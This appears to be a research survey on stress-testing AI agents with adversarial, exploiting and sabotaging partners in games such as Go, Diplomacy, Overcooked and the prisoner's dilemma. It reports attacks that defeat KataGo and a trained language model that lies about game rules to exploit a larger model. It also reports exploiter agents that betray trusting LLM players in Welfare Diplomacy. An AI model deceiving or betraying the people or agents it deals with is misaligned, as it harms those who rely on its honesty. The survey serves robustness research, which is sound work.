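*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers froze its policy and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for winning. The new blocker never stood up but collapsed into contorted positions on the ground, and it won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

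Two checks helped to explain why the adversary won. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to defeat the runner. The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. A normal blocker's share of wins rose from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary the runner now won 99% of the time, which showed that the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way.

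In a sumo game, where falling over loses the match, two of the three adversaries did worse than ordinary opponents. Retraining a victim against its adversary protected it from that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that won by physically interfering with the victim.

Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because in collaborative ones, such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable, so a successful attack would not prove that the victim had a flaw. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) tested adversarial policies in competitive games that are not zero-sum, but still scored the attacks by wins and ties. Retraining made victims substantially more resilient, including to adversaries produced by other algorithms.

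*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that an adversary can make even a highly skilled agent fail, as the robots did. The researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their first adversary faced KataGo without its usual search through future moves and tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule, a second adversary lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

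Yet human amateurs beat this adversary. Wang and colleagues wanted this result, because training a better Go player than KataGo would not have exposed any particular weakness. The attack took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human experts later learned the attack and used it unaided to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others:

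- The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. After further training against the new version, at 8% of the cost of the defence, the adversary won 92% of games.
- The researchers then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against the final version at a moderate search setting.
- A Go program with a different type of neural network also fell to the ring attack.

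People can explain to a novice how to avoid the trap, but the programs learned to avoid only the versions they had practised against. This is a serious problem for the hope that skill brings safety in the worst case, because Go is a favourable setting for defence, with clear rules, few ways to attack and programs far better than any human. The defences still made attacks harder. The adversary from the final round of alternation won only 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.

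### What a failed attack proves

Go has too many positions for anyone to compute the worst possible partner. A trained exploiter only approximates that partner, so its success gives a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against frozen versions of Solly, an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against an early version and less against more experienced ones. Solly had evidently improved, but better exploiters might have earned more.

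Studies also report exploitability on different scales. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures it in a two-player game as the exploiter's success rate, so an even contest scores 0.5 rather than 0. The exploiter passed 0.5 against every training method and reached 0.96 from one side of the game in the weakest result listed. Arumugam and colleagues report zero exploitability for two models in a simple form of poker, but they tested only against a fixed pool of adversaries and note that this is not true worst-case exploitability. A search that needs less computation may help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which can search for game situations where an agent fails without having to train an opponent.

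Gray and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of exploiter can matter. In their game, no-press Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe without exchanging messages. The players' scores add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%. Two leading human players each played repeatedly against six copies of each program. Against a program that imitated human play, these experts scored 22.5%, while a trained exploiter scored at least 54%.

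Adding search produced a stronger program, SearchBot, against which the experts scored only 5.7%. SearchBot needed a minute or more per turn, too slow for training an exploiter against it, so the researchers trained one against a faster imitation. The exploiter scored at least 42% against that imitation. SearchBot is probably harder to exploit, but nobody knows by how much, and the experts' low score is not enough to tell.

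Diplomacy also shows that the zero-sum equivalence needs two players. When the exploiter takes 54%, the six copies share the remaining 46%, or about 7.7% each. The exploiter is then about 40 percentage points above the average, while each copy is less than 7 points below it. An exploiter might also raise its score by taking territory from some copies and sparing others. A partner trying to minimize one particular copy's score would not do this.

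### Welfare Diplomacy

In ordinary Diplomacy, players can only gain at one another's expense. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules so that all players can do well. Each year a player earns points equal to its supply centres (the territories that matter for scoring) minus its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years and has no single winner. A player that disarms earns more, but its neighbours may then invade.

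The researchers had language models play all seven countries and exchange messages. They measured cooperation by *Nash welfare*, the product of the players' payoffs, and reported its seventh root. GPT-4 scored highest among the models, mostly because its copies disarmed together.

The researchers first tried to build exploiters by prompting language models to exploit the other players, which worked poorly. They then combined GPT-4 with a program trained on ordinary Diplomacy. The exploiter played as GPT-4 until the other players had ten or fewer units between them or three years had passed, then switched to the trained program. Once it had captured more than ten supply centres, or two years remained, it switched back to GPT-4, disarmed and collected points. This timing let it betray the others when they were weakest and still have time to profit.

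The score compares each exploiter's payoff with what the same country earned when all seven played normally. For a coalition, it uses the gain of the less successful exploiter, then takes the highest such gain among the coalitions tested. One exploiter could profit alone. With two, the score fell because they had to share what they conquered, but the other countries were no safer, since two exploiters took more of the map than one. If a lone exploiter gained 6 points and a pair gained 4 and 3, the score would drop from 6 to 3 while the total taken rose from 6 to 7.

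Neither measure shows how much the exploited models lost. The exploitability score includes only the exploiters' payoffs, and the researchers reported Nash welfare for games in which all seven players used the same policy. Nash welfare fell when all seven GPT-4 players switched to the exploiter policy. In a game with one exploiter and six victims, it could reflect the victims' losses even if the total payoff stayed the same. In an invented example, seven countries earn 4 points each, so the total is 28 and the root Nash welfare is 4. If one country instead earns 16 and the others earn 2 each, the total is still 28, but the root Nash welfare falls to about 2.7.

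The transcripts were more informative about the victims, which left territory undefended and kept disarming while their neighbours attacked. They kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiters long after the fighting began, and Mukobi and colleagues call them "extremely dovish and credulous". The numerical results are less reliable than this description because each group of exploiters played only one game. The models are also long out of date, although the game is still in use. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses a four-year version to evaluate machine translation between players.

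### Language models against trained exploiters

More recent tests train one language model to exploit another directly. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages and then claim coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the coins are split in proportion to the claims. Both players do best over time if they tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take all ten coins.

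The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to maximise its own reward against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the small model was earning more than its partner, and its reward kept rising as its partner's fell. It sometimes lied about the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B would accept. An attack on GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, gave a similar result in a single training run. Both target models ran at low reasoning effort, so these results may be weak evidence of how they would perform at higher effort.

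In the same game, greedy partners gained little but greatly reduced the cooperative models' payoff. Models trained to maximise the joint reward earned 49.9 each per round when they played one another. When they played greedy models, they earned 17.5 and the greedy models earned 50.6. Deviating from cooperation thus gained the deviator 0.7 per round and reduced its partner's payoff by 32.4. A specialised exploiter could not have gained much more, because even a player who took every coin in every round would average only 55. The cooperative models therefore look nearly unexploitable when exploitability is measured by the deviator's gain.

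Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to train a good negotiator in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, but their buyer also exploits the seller it trained against. The buyer's reward was its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. If the budget is $50, the cost is $30 and they agree on $35, the buyer scores 0.75 and the seller keeps the other quarter of the gap. If they reach no deal, both get nothing.

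Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its full budget. In the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open much lower, and by rounds 12 to 20 its offers were so low that talks often collapsed. It then learned to combine low offers with persuasion, and eventually captured more of the available gains than models over ten times its size. A buyer trained to minimise the seller's payoff would have settled on making talks collapse, since the seller then earns nothing. This buyer changed its strategy because it also earned nothing when talks collapsed.

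The experiment also limited how much the seller could be harmed. The software intercepted any response in which the seller went below its cost, so that the buyer couldn't profit from such mistakes. This makes sense for training a buyer, but in a test of the seller it rules out one of the most important failures, a sale at a loss.

### What the agent's own payoff can and cannot reveal

A low payoff against an exploiter is good evidence that the agent fails to protect its own side. The cause may be naivety, as with the models that trusted invaders in Welfare Diplomacy, or a blind spot, as with KataGo. Testers can't distinguish these causes from the payoff alone. They also need the transcripts, or an experiment like the one in which Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner.

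A low payoff against a payoff minimiser is harder to interpret. In a cooperative game, the minimiser may wreck the shared task, which *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls self-sabotage. In Halpern's bargain, an agent that stays earns 0 instead of 2 when its partner leaves, but its regret is only 1, because leaving too would have earned it 1.

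An agent can also score well while harming others. In Halpern's bargain, an agent that leaves at once has the best guarantee, because it gets the security level of 1 whatever its partners do. But in a group of 100, if the other 99 stay, its leaving cuts the joint payoff from 200 to 1.

The deviator's gain can similarly miss harm to bystanders. Arumugam and colleagues point out that a cartel can be a Nash equilibrium. If no firm can earn more by cutting its price, the deviator's gain is zero, however much customers overpay.

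## Partners that lower joint welfare

An agent's own payoff leaves out its partners' losses. A tester can include them by searching for a welfare minimiser, the partner that makes joint welfare as low as possible. This partner often ruins the outcome on its own, so no agent could have done better. Much of the research on cooperative games has therefore focused on excluding such partners without also excluding those that expose real flaws.

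### How to combine the payoffs

A *welfare function* turns the players' payoffs into a single score. For two players with payoffs *r* and *c*, the three that *GT-HarmBench* compares are:

- the sum, *r* + *c*
- the payoff of the worse-off player, min(*r*, *c*)
- the Nash product, (*r* − *r*₀)(*c* − *c*₀), where *r*₀ and *c*₀ are the lowest payoffs each player can get in the game.

The same outcome is best under all three functions in every benchmark scenario except Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. The table gives scores for the prisoner's dilemma and a version of Chicken from Lauffer and colleagues.

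| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Worse-off player | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Dilemma: one defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dilemma: both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken: both swerve | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Chicken: one swerves | −1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 99 |
| Chicken: neither swerves | −10, −10 | −20 | −10 | 0 |

In Chicken, the sum is the same whether one driver swerves or both do, while the other two functions rank both swerving higher. But a tester looking for the worst partner needs to know which outcome is worst. All three functions have the same worst outcome in Chicken, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. There, the sum is lowest when both players defect, while the other two functions are lowest when only one defects, because the lone cooperator gets the lowest payoff in the game. The prisoner's dilemma is also the benchmark's most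 common game, with 490 of its 1,535 scenarios.

The choice of which score to minimise changes the partner's behaviour. Against an agent that always defects, a partner defects if it minimises the sum and cooperates if it minimises either of the other scores. Its cooperation shows that the agent exploits cooperators, but not how much the pair can lose together.

None of the three functions includes bystanders. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, the defence ministers of two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Only the two sides have payoffs, although a war could also harm neighbouring countries. A tester can add bystanders' payoffs to the sum, but gains for one group may then hide losses for another. For example, when two sellers set prices for a customer, adding the customer's losses made all five simple agents look equally bad. The rest of this discussion uses the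 sum of the players' payoffs.

### The price of malice

Joint welfare can be low even if nobody is trying to lower it. *GT-HarmBench* had 15 language models play its scenarios against copies of themselves, and they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff only 61% of the time. When different models played each other, the figure was 6 percentage points lower on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. To measure the damage a malicious player does, a tester needs to subtract the damage that ordinary players already do.

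Moscibroda and co-authors introduced a measure for this, the *price of malice*. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Byzantine Game Theory*, describe it as the decline in a system of selfish players once malicious ones join. They contrast it with the *price of anarchy*, which compares selfish players with cooperating ones. If *C*(*b*) is the total cost to the selfish players in the worst equilibrium with *b* malicious players present, the price of malice is

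*C*(*b*) / *C*(0).

A ratio of 2 means that malicious players double the others' costs. The ratio can also fall below 1, which means that malicious players lower those costs. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Its theme, protecting computers from a virus, comes from a game that Moscibroda and co-authors studied.

Two people own connected computers. Each expects to lose 4 to a virus if neither installs protection. Installing protection costs 3 and reduces each owner's expected loss by 2. There may also be an attacker who inflicts a further loss of 2 on any unprotected computer.

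| Who installs protection | Owners' costs without the attacker | Owners' costs with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the first owner | 5, 2 | 5, 4 |
| Neither | 4, 4 | 6, 6 |

Without the attacker, each owner saves 1 by leaving the computer unprotected, whatever the other does. Neither installs protection, and the total cost is 8. With the attacker, each owner saves 1 by installing protection. Both install it, so the attacker has nothing to attack, and the total cost is 6. The price of malice is 6/8, or 0.75.

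The owners gain because the threat changes their behaviour. This can't happen in a test that fixes the agent's policy and searches over all partners. Those partners include ordinary selfish ones, so the lowest joint payoff the search finds can't be higher than the joint payoff with a selfish partner.

The price of malice also describes a whole system and does not score individual agents. It assumes that the selfish players are in equilibrium, but an individual agent may be far from playing one.

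### When the partner ruins the outcome by itself

In many cooperative tasks, a partner can lower joint welfare just by refusing to do its share. Lauffer and colleagues use the term *self-sabotage* when an adversarial objective leads a partner to act against its own interest in the game. One of their examples has these payoffs, with the evaluated agent's first:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
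|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Agent plays B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

A welfare minimiser plays E against every agent, because both players then get −1 whatever the agent does. The joint payoff is always −2, so a highly skilled agent gets the same score as one that acts at random.

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to require the partner to be rational in a limited sense. Its policy must be a *best response* to at least one policy it could face, meaning that no other policy would earn it more there. The tester then looks for

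min *W*(*a*, *s*), taken over every *s* that is a best response to some *a*′,

where *W* is joint welfare, *a* is the evaluated agent's policy and *s* is the partner's. The policy *a*′ can be anyone's. It need not be the evaluated agent's.

In the table, C is the partner's best reply to A, and D is its best reply to B. E is never a best reply, so the constraint removes it. The lowest joint payoff is now 0 for an agent that always plays A, when the partner plays D, and 2 for an agent that always plays B, when the partner plays C. An agent that plays A with probability 3/8 and B otherwise has an expected joint payoff of at least 3.125 whether the partner plays C or D. The test now ranks the agents and indicates how each could improve.

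A constrained partner can still respond badly to the agent being evaluated. In Chicken, going straight is the best reply to a driver who swerves, so the constraint allows a partner that always goes straight. If the evaluated agent also goes straight, both lose 10. Lauffer and colleagues found that the constraint changed nothing in this game. It also changes nothing in two-player zero-sum games, because the worst partner for the agent is already playing a best reply to it.

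In a large game nobody can check every *a*′, so Lauffer and colleagues train the partner with a helper, which they call a manipulator. The partner practises with the helper in a separate copy of the game, where it learns mainly to maximise its own reward. The helper adjusts its play so that the habits the partner picks up will hurt the evaluated agent. To guide this, the training program calculates how a change in the helper's play would alter the partner's next learning step. The researchers discard the helper after training. They have no proof that the resulting partner is always fully rational.

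### What rational attackers found

Lauffer and colleagues compared attacks in a simulated world where two players collect red and green coins. When the players meet, the program draws a coin from each player's collection, and both score 1 if the colours match. In this version neither player can see where the other is. The table shows five of the seven agents tested. The last column is for a rational attacker that maximises the agent's regret. The researchers estimated regret by comparing the agent's reward with that of a second agent trained to do well with the attacker.

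| Agent's training | Reward in training | Unconstrained attacker | Rational attacker | Rational attacker using regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Diverse rational partners | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Rational attackers | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational attackers using regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Unconstrained attackers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unconstrained attacker collected no coins, which left all seven agents with a score of 0. Two of them had already scored 0 in training, where their own partners sabotaged the game. Because every score is the same, we can't use them to tell which agents are robust.

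The rational attacker avoided this problem but barely affected the self-play agent, which had trained only with copies of itself. The agent scored 0.96 against the rational attacker but only 0.16 against the regret-based one, so a tester who used only the rational attacker could have wrongly concluded that the agent was robust. Testers who exclude sabotage therefore still need a search method that can find an agent's weaknesses.

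The clearest success came in Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a kitchen and both earn points for each soup they deliver. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a rational attacker. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise around the small kitchen. The attacker moved counterclockwise, and each waited for the other to get out of the way. Moving counterclockwise works well with a cook who does the same, so the attack exposed a rigid habit in the agent.

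Sabotage in the same kitchen produced similar scores. An older training method, adversarial diversity, rewards agents for doing well with their own training partner and badly with others. Its agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. The low score came from agents standing in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish, rather than from a different way of cooking. With the rationality constraint added, the method produced agents that scored 240 with both groups. A tester could not distinguish a clash of habits from a blocked dispenser using the scores of 4.6 and 1.25 alone, so watching the games matters here too.

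### Welfare regret

A tester can also deal with sabotage by leaving the choice of partners open and scoring the agent by its *welfare regret*, the shortfall from the best possible agent:

regret(*a*, *s*) = max *W*(*a*′, *s*) − *W*(*a*, *s*), with the maximum taken over all policies *a*′.

In Lauffer and colleagues' table, a partner that plays E causes no regret, because the joint payoff is −2 whatever the agent does. If the agent always plays A, a partner that plays D causes a regret of 5, because playing B would have raised the joint payoff from 0 to 5. A search for the highest regret therefore does not select E, even without a rationality constraint.

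Maximising regret does not always lead to a competent partner, however. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, show this with a game in which both players receive the same reward:

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 5 | 1 |
| **Agent plays B** | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the agent plays A with probability *p*. Its regret is 0 if the partner plays X and 1 − *p* if the partner plays Y. Unless the agent always plays A, the partner that maximises regret plays Y, which also minimises the reward. By playing Y, the partner gives up at least 4 points to expose a regret of at most 1.

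This is a bigger problem in training than in testing. An agent that always plays B has a regret of 1, which is exactly what it could have gained by playing A, so the score is fair. But an agent that trains with such partners gets little practice with competent ones. A tester may also miss a smaller flaw that matters more because it appears with partners the agent is likely to meet.

Wang and colleagues correct the search by adding a bonus for competence. The partner's score becomes the agent's regret plus λ times the highest reward that any agent could reach with that partner. In the example, X scores 5λ and Y scores 1 − *p* + λ. Any λ above 1/4 makes X the better choice against every agent. More generally, if *R*max is the highest reward any pair can reach and *R*min is the lowest the evaluated agent gets with any partner, the chosen partner must be able to reach at least

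(λ*R*max + *R*min) / (λ + 1)

with its ideal teammate. A larger λ raises this floor, but it also draws the search away from the agent's weaknesses.

### Partners that sabotage only some teammates

A partner can be fully competent with its ideal teammate and still sabotage the game with any other. Wang and colleagues built a five-round game to study this, in which both players choose H, T or S at the same time. They earn 1 if both choose H or both choose T, and 0 if one chooses each. If either chooses S, both lose 1 and the game ends.

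A partner could play H until the other player plays anything else, then switch to S for good. With a teammate that always plays H, this partner never switches and earns the maximum of 5, so it meets any minimum standard of competence measured from the start of the game. It is also a best response to that teammate, so it passes Lauffer and colleagues' test. But an agent that opens with T gets no chance to recover.

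Wang and colleagues measure both regret and competence from the situations that arise during play, including those that arise only with the evaluated agent. A partner that becomes useless after a mistake then loses its bonus. They compared this objective with ordinary regret, which is measured from the start of the game. In more than a third of the 341 situations in which the game could continue, the partner trained on ordinary regret was almost certain to play S. The partner trained on the new objective almost never played S.

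Requiring competence in every situation can exclude reasonable behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that works in a narrow kitchen and shuts down for the rest of the session when someone comes too close, after which no teammate can complete a dish. The robot would behave the same way whether it learned this from a safety rule or from an objective that rewarded it for harming one particular teammate. Wang and colleagues therefore define sabotage by the objective that produces a partner rather than by what the partner does.

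### Minimising welfare or maximising regret

The best evidence on how the two objectives compare comes from training. Researchers train agents with each kind of partner, then test how well the agents do with new partners. This measures how useful each kind of partner is for training, which is related to but different from how well it would expose flaws in a test.

Wang and colleagues' method did best on average in five of six cooperative tasks. In the sixth, an Overcooked kitchen with a divided floor, training against partners that minimised the shared reward did best. Each cook in that kitchen could work alone, so even a hostile partner couldn't stop the agent from earning points. In two tasks where the players had to coordinate to score at all, training against reward minimisers did worst of the methods compared.

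In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) limited sabotage in a different way. They trained a model to imitate many cooperative players, then froze it, so that an adversary could choose which player the model imitated but could not teach it new behaviour. One adversary chose players that minimised the shared reward, and another chose those that maximised the agent's regret. In a complex Overcooked kitchen, the agent trained against the regret-maximising adversary did better with a simulated human partner.

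The reward-minimising adversary kept returning to a small group of poor players, including one that stood still in a corner. The frozen model prevented active sabotage but not idleness. The regret-maximising adversary instead moved on to new players as training progressed.

Chaudhary and colleagues estimate regret as a player's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. The copy may not be the player's best teammate, so the estimate can be too low. For example, two idle cooks score nothing together, so the estimated regret with an idle cook is zero or less, even if the agent fails to make soup that a good agent could have made alone.

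Villin and colleagues report results more favourable to minimisation. They trained policies against the mix of partners that gave the lowest reward or the highest regret. Their reward counts only the payoffs to the evaluated agent's copies. It still reflects joint welfare in their cooking game, because a delivery rewards both players equally, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives each policy's worst scores with the training partners in a three-round dilemma and with Melting Pot's unseen partners in the cooking game.

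| Training target | Dilemma: lowest reward | Dilemma: highest regret | Cooking: lowest reward | Cooking: highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 3.00 | 9.00 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Highest regret | 2.26 | 3.79 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Average reward | 2.00 | 4.97 | 106.3 | 228.1 |
| Self-play | 0.47 | 10.19 | 29.0 | 293.4 |

In the dilemma, each worst-case policy did best on the measure it had trained for. The policy trained on the lowest reward mostly defected, which guaranteed it 1 point a round. But late in training it had faced only a partner that always defected, and it had not learned how to respond to one willing to cooperate. In this version mutual cooperation gives each player 4 points a round, so two players that always defected would score 6 points between them over three rounds, compared with 24 if they always cooperated.

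In the cooking game, the policy trained on the lowest reward did better on both measures with Melting Pot's partners. With another set of unseen partners, the two worst-case policies had nearly the same lowest reward, at 66.0 and 65.1.

The choice of partners probably explains much of the difference from Chaudhary and colleagues' result. Villin and colleagues used a fixed group of partners that had learned to cook, and assumed that none could make the agent's actions irrelevant. They note that without this assumption, the worst mix could consist entirely of hopeless partners, and the agent would learn nothing. Minimising the reward seems to work when somebody has already removed such partners, while maximising regret steers the search away from them.

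### Real saboteurs

Both remedies leave out partners that some agents will meet. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer describe bidders who win an auction and then don't complete the purchase, leaving the seller with concert tickets or food that will soon be worthless. A test that admits only rational partners might exclude these bidders, since they gain nothing within the auction.

Azouvi and Hicks (2019), in *SoK*, a survey of security models for cryptocurrencies, explain that security researchers usually try to withstand any adversary, whatever its motives, while game theorists usually assume that players want to maximise their payoffs. The two approaches become more similar if the adversary highly values a successful attack. In May 2019, for example, taking over half of Bitcoin's computing power for an hour would have cost about $670,000. That might look irrational to someone who counts only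 the rewards inside the Bitcoin system, but it could be rational for an attacker who expected to profit from a collapse in Bitcoin's price. Whether a saboteur counts as rational therefore depends on which payoffs the tester includes.

Defenders of the constraint can reply that a test with an unrestricted saboteur mostly measures how fragile the setting is and shows little about the agent's disposition. If one cook can block the only plate dispenser, every agent in that kitchen fails, and a second dispenser would help more than a better agent. Similarly, the seller in the auction could make bids binding.

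This reply is convincing when the agent can't limit the damage, but often it can. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer give the example of four boxes labelled 8, 7, 5 and 4, one of which an adversary has emptied. Someone who always picks the box labelled 8 may get nothing. Someone who chooses at random among the first three, with probabilities of about 27%, 31% and 43%, can expect at least 4.27 whichever box is empty. The adversary is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the chooser's policy.

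A tester can separate the two sources of loss. If *W*\* is the highest joint welfare possible in the game, then

*W*\* − *W*(*a*, *s*) = [*W*\* − max *W*(*a*′, *s*)] + regret(*a*, *s*).

The term in brackets is the loss that even the best agent would suffer with this partner, and the regret is the loss that the evaluated agent adds. In Lauffer and colleagues' table, if the partner plays E, the whole loss of 7 is in the bracketed term. If the partner plays D and the agent always plays A, the whole loss of 5 is regret.

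This calculation can still be unfair to an agent that defends itself. Against a constant defector in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates has zero regret, while tit for tat has a regret of 27 because it stops giving points to the partner exploiting it. Whether this should count against tit for tat depends on the safety claim the test is meant to support.

If the partner is a deliberate saboteur, the tester can leave its payoff out of the total, as the price of malice does. With two players, this leaves only the agent's own payoff, and tit for tat again ranks above the constant cooperator. With three or more, the total still includes the other honest players' payoffs, so the tester can see whether the agent helps to protect those players or makes sabotage easier.

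## Partners that provoke conflict

A provoking partner does something small, such as breaking one promise or making one threat, and most of the damage comes from how the evaluated agent responds, whereas a saboteur ruins the outcome through its own moves. To score that response, a tester needs a definition that distinguishes conflict from other causes of low joint welfare.

### What counts as conflict

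Conflict is costly hostile action that leaves the parties worse off than a settlement they could have reached. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) illustrates this with a game about US pressure on Denmark over Greenland, an autonomous territory within the Danish kingdom. The US payoff is listed first.

| | Denmark accepts | Denmark resists |
|---|---|---|
| **US offers partnership** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
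| **US applies pressure** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the US applies pressure and Denmark resists, both get 0. This is conflict, because both would do better in a partnership, or even if Denmark gave in. If Denmark gives in, the US has coerced it without conflict. The joint payoff is then 4, the same as in a partnership, so a test of joint welfare would not detect the coercion.

Clumsiness can reduce joint welfare as much as conflict does. Two cooks who keep getting in each other's way may deliver no more soup than two who are feuding, but the clumsy cooks aren't trying to hurt each other. Provocation also differs from exploitation, because the provoking partner may gain nothing. In the table, if the US insists on pressure and Denmark resists, the US ends with 0.

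A partner can provoke an agent in several ways, and the tester needs to rule out an innocent explanation for each before drawing conclusions about the agent's disposition.

| Provocation | What a hostile response may reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One hostile move, then cooperation | Unforgivingness | The agent had good reason to expect more attacks |
| An insult or unfair offer | Spite or punitiveness | The agent was holding out for a better offer |
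| A threat | Coerciveness, if the agent threatens back | The agent did not understand the threat |
| An ambiguous or accidental move | Suspicion, a readiness to assume hostility | An attack was the likeliest reading |

### One hostile move

*Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 never cooperated again in the repeated prisoner's dilemma after its partner defected. Grim trigger, the most easily provoked agent in the ten-round game, plays the same way. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models vary widely.

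*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one example, the partner cooperated for four rounds and then defected twice. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in the next round, while GPT-5 Nano defected. These are single responses, so they show that some newer models can forgive two defections, but not how often they do.

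GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, including the first, when no partner had yet defected against it. Its defection is therefore not evidence that it is unforgiving either. Cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models also fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases, so the results of a forgiveness test may not hold for a product's next version.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, measured forgiveness as how often a model cooperated again right after its partner had defected against its cooperation. In a tournament where one player always moved at random, this rate rose from 15.5% to 23.4% for OpenAI's model and from 3.4% to 11.0% for Google's. An agent gains nothing by forgiving a random player, because that player's next move doesn't depend on how anyone treats it, though the models may have been allowing for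 accidents.

Such rates cover only the next round. Singh and colleagues similarly define forgivingness as the fraction of a partner's defections that a player answers with cooperation in the next round. Tit for tat and grim trigger both score 0, so the tester also needs a partner that makes amends to tell them apart. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) includes three suitable versions of the dilemma. In the first, the partner has just defected after three rounds of cooperation. In the second, it has apologised for an earlier defection, and in the third, it has cooperated for two rounds since defecting. An agent that defects only in the first version may just be cautious, while one that defects in all three looks unforgiving.

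Even then, the agent may have had good reason to expect another attack. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, calculate when a defection is more likely to be a slip than a deliberate move. Suppose that accidents reverse each intended move with probability ε, and that before the defection the agent believed with probability *p* that its partner meant to cooperate. The probability of a slip is then

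*p*ε / [*p*ε + (1 − *p*)(1 − ε)].

This exceeds one half only if *p* is greater than 1 − ε. With an error rate of 5%, an agent that was 90% confident in its partner should put the chance of a slip at about 32%, so it could reasonably treat the defection as deliberate.

Mahadew and Shock also consider a run of *h* rounds, where *p* is the probability in each round that the partner still means to cooperate. The agent can attribute at most

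½ [*h* + ln(*p*ʰ / (1 − *p*ʰ)) / ln((1 − ε) / ε)]

defections to accident, rounded down. With *p* at 95%, an error rate of 10% and five rounds, it can excuse two. A tester who wants to measure forgiveness should therefore tell the agent how common accidents are. Otherwise the result also depends on the agent's guess about the error rate.

Mahadew and Shock tested simulated learning agents, not language models. An agent that inferred its partner's intentions did better against tit for tat than one that took every move at face value. But when two intention-inferring agents played each other, mutual cooperation fell to 25% of rounds as the error rate rose from 10% to 15%, because each took the other's retaliation as further evidence of hostility. An agent that forgives tit for tat can still feud with a copy of itself, so testers should try both partners.

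### Unfair offers and insults

A spiteful agent wants others to have less regardless of what they have done, while a punitive agent will accept a loss to hurt somebody who has broken a norm. If an agent rejects a partner's insultingly low offer and leaves both of them worse off, either trait could be responsible.

The *money-burning game* can isolate spite because a player can spend its own money to reduce another's but gains nothing by doing so. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) used a version in which human participants each received 40 tokens, worth £0.40, and could spend them to cut strangers' bonuses. The strangers had earned those bonuses by looking up a language model's answers, and the researchers intended this to be the main reason for punishing them. That version therefore measures punitiveness at least as much as spite. Testing an AI agent for spite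 alone requires a target that has done nothing wrong.

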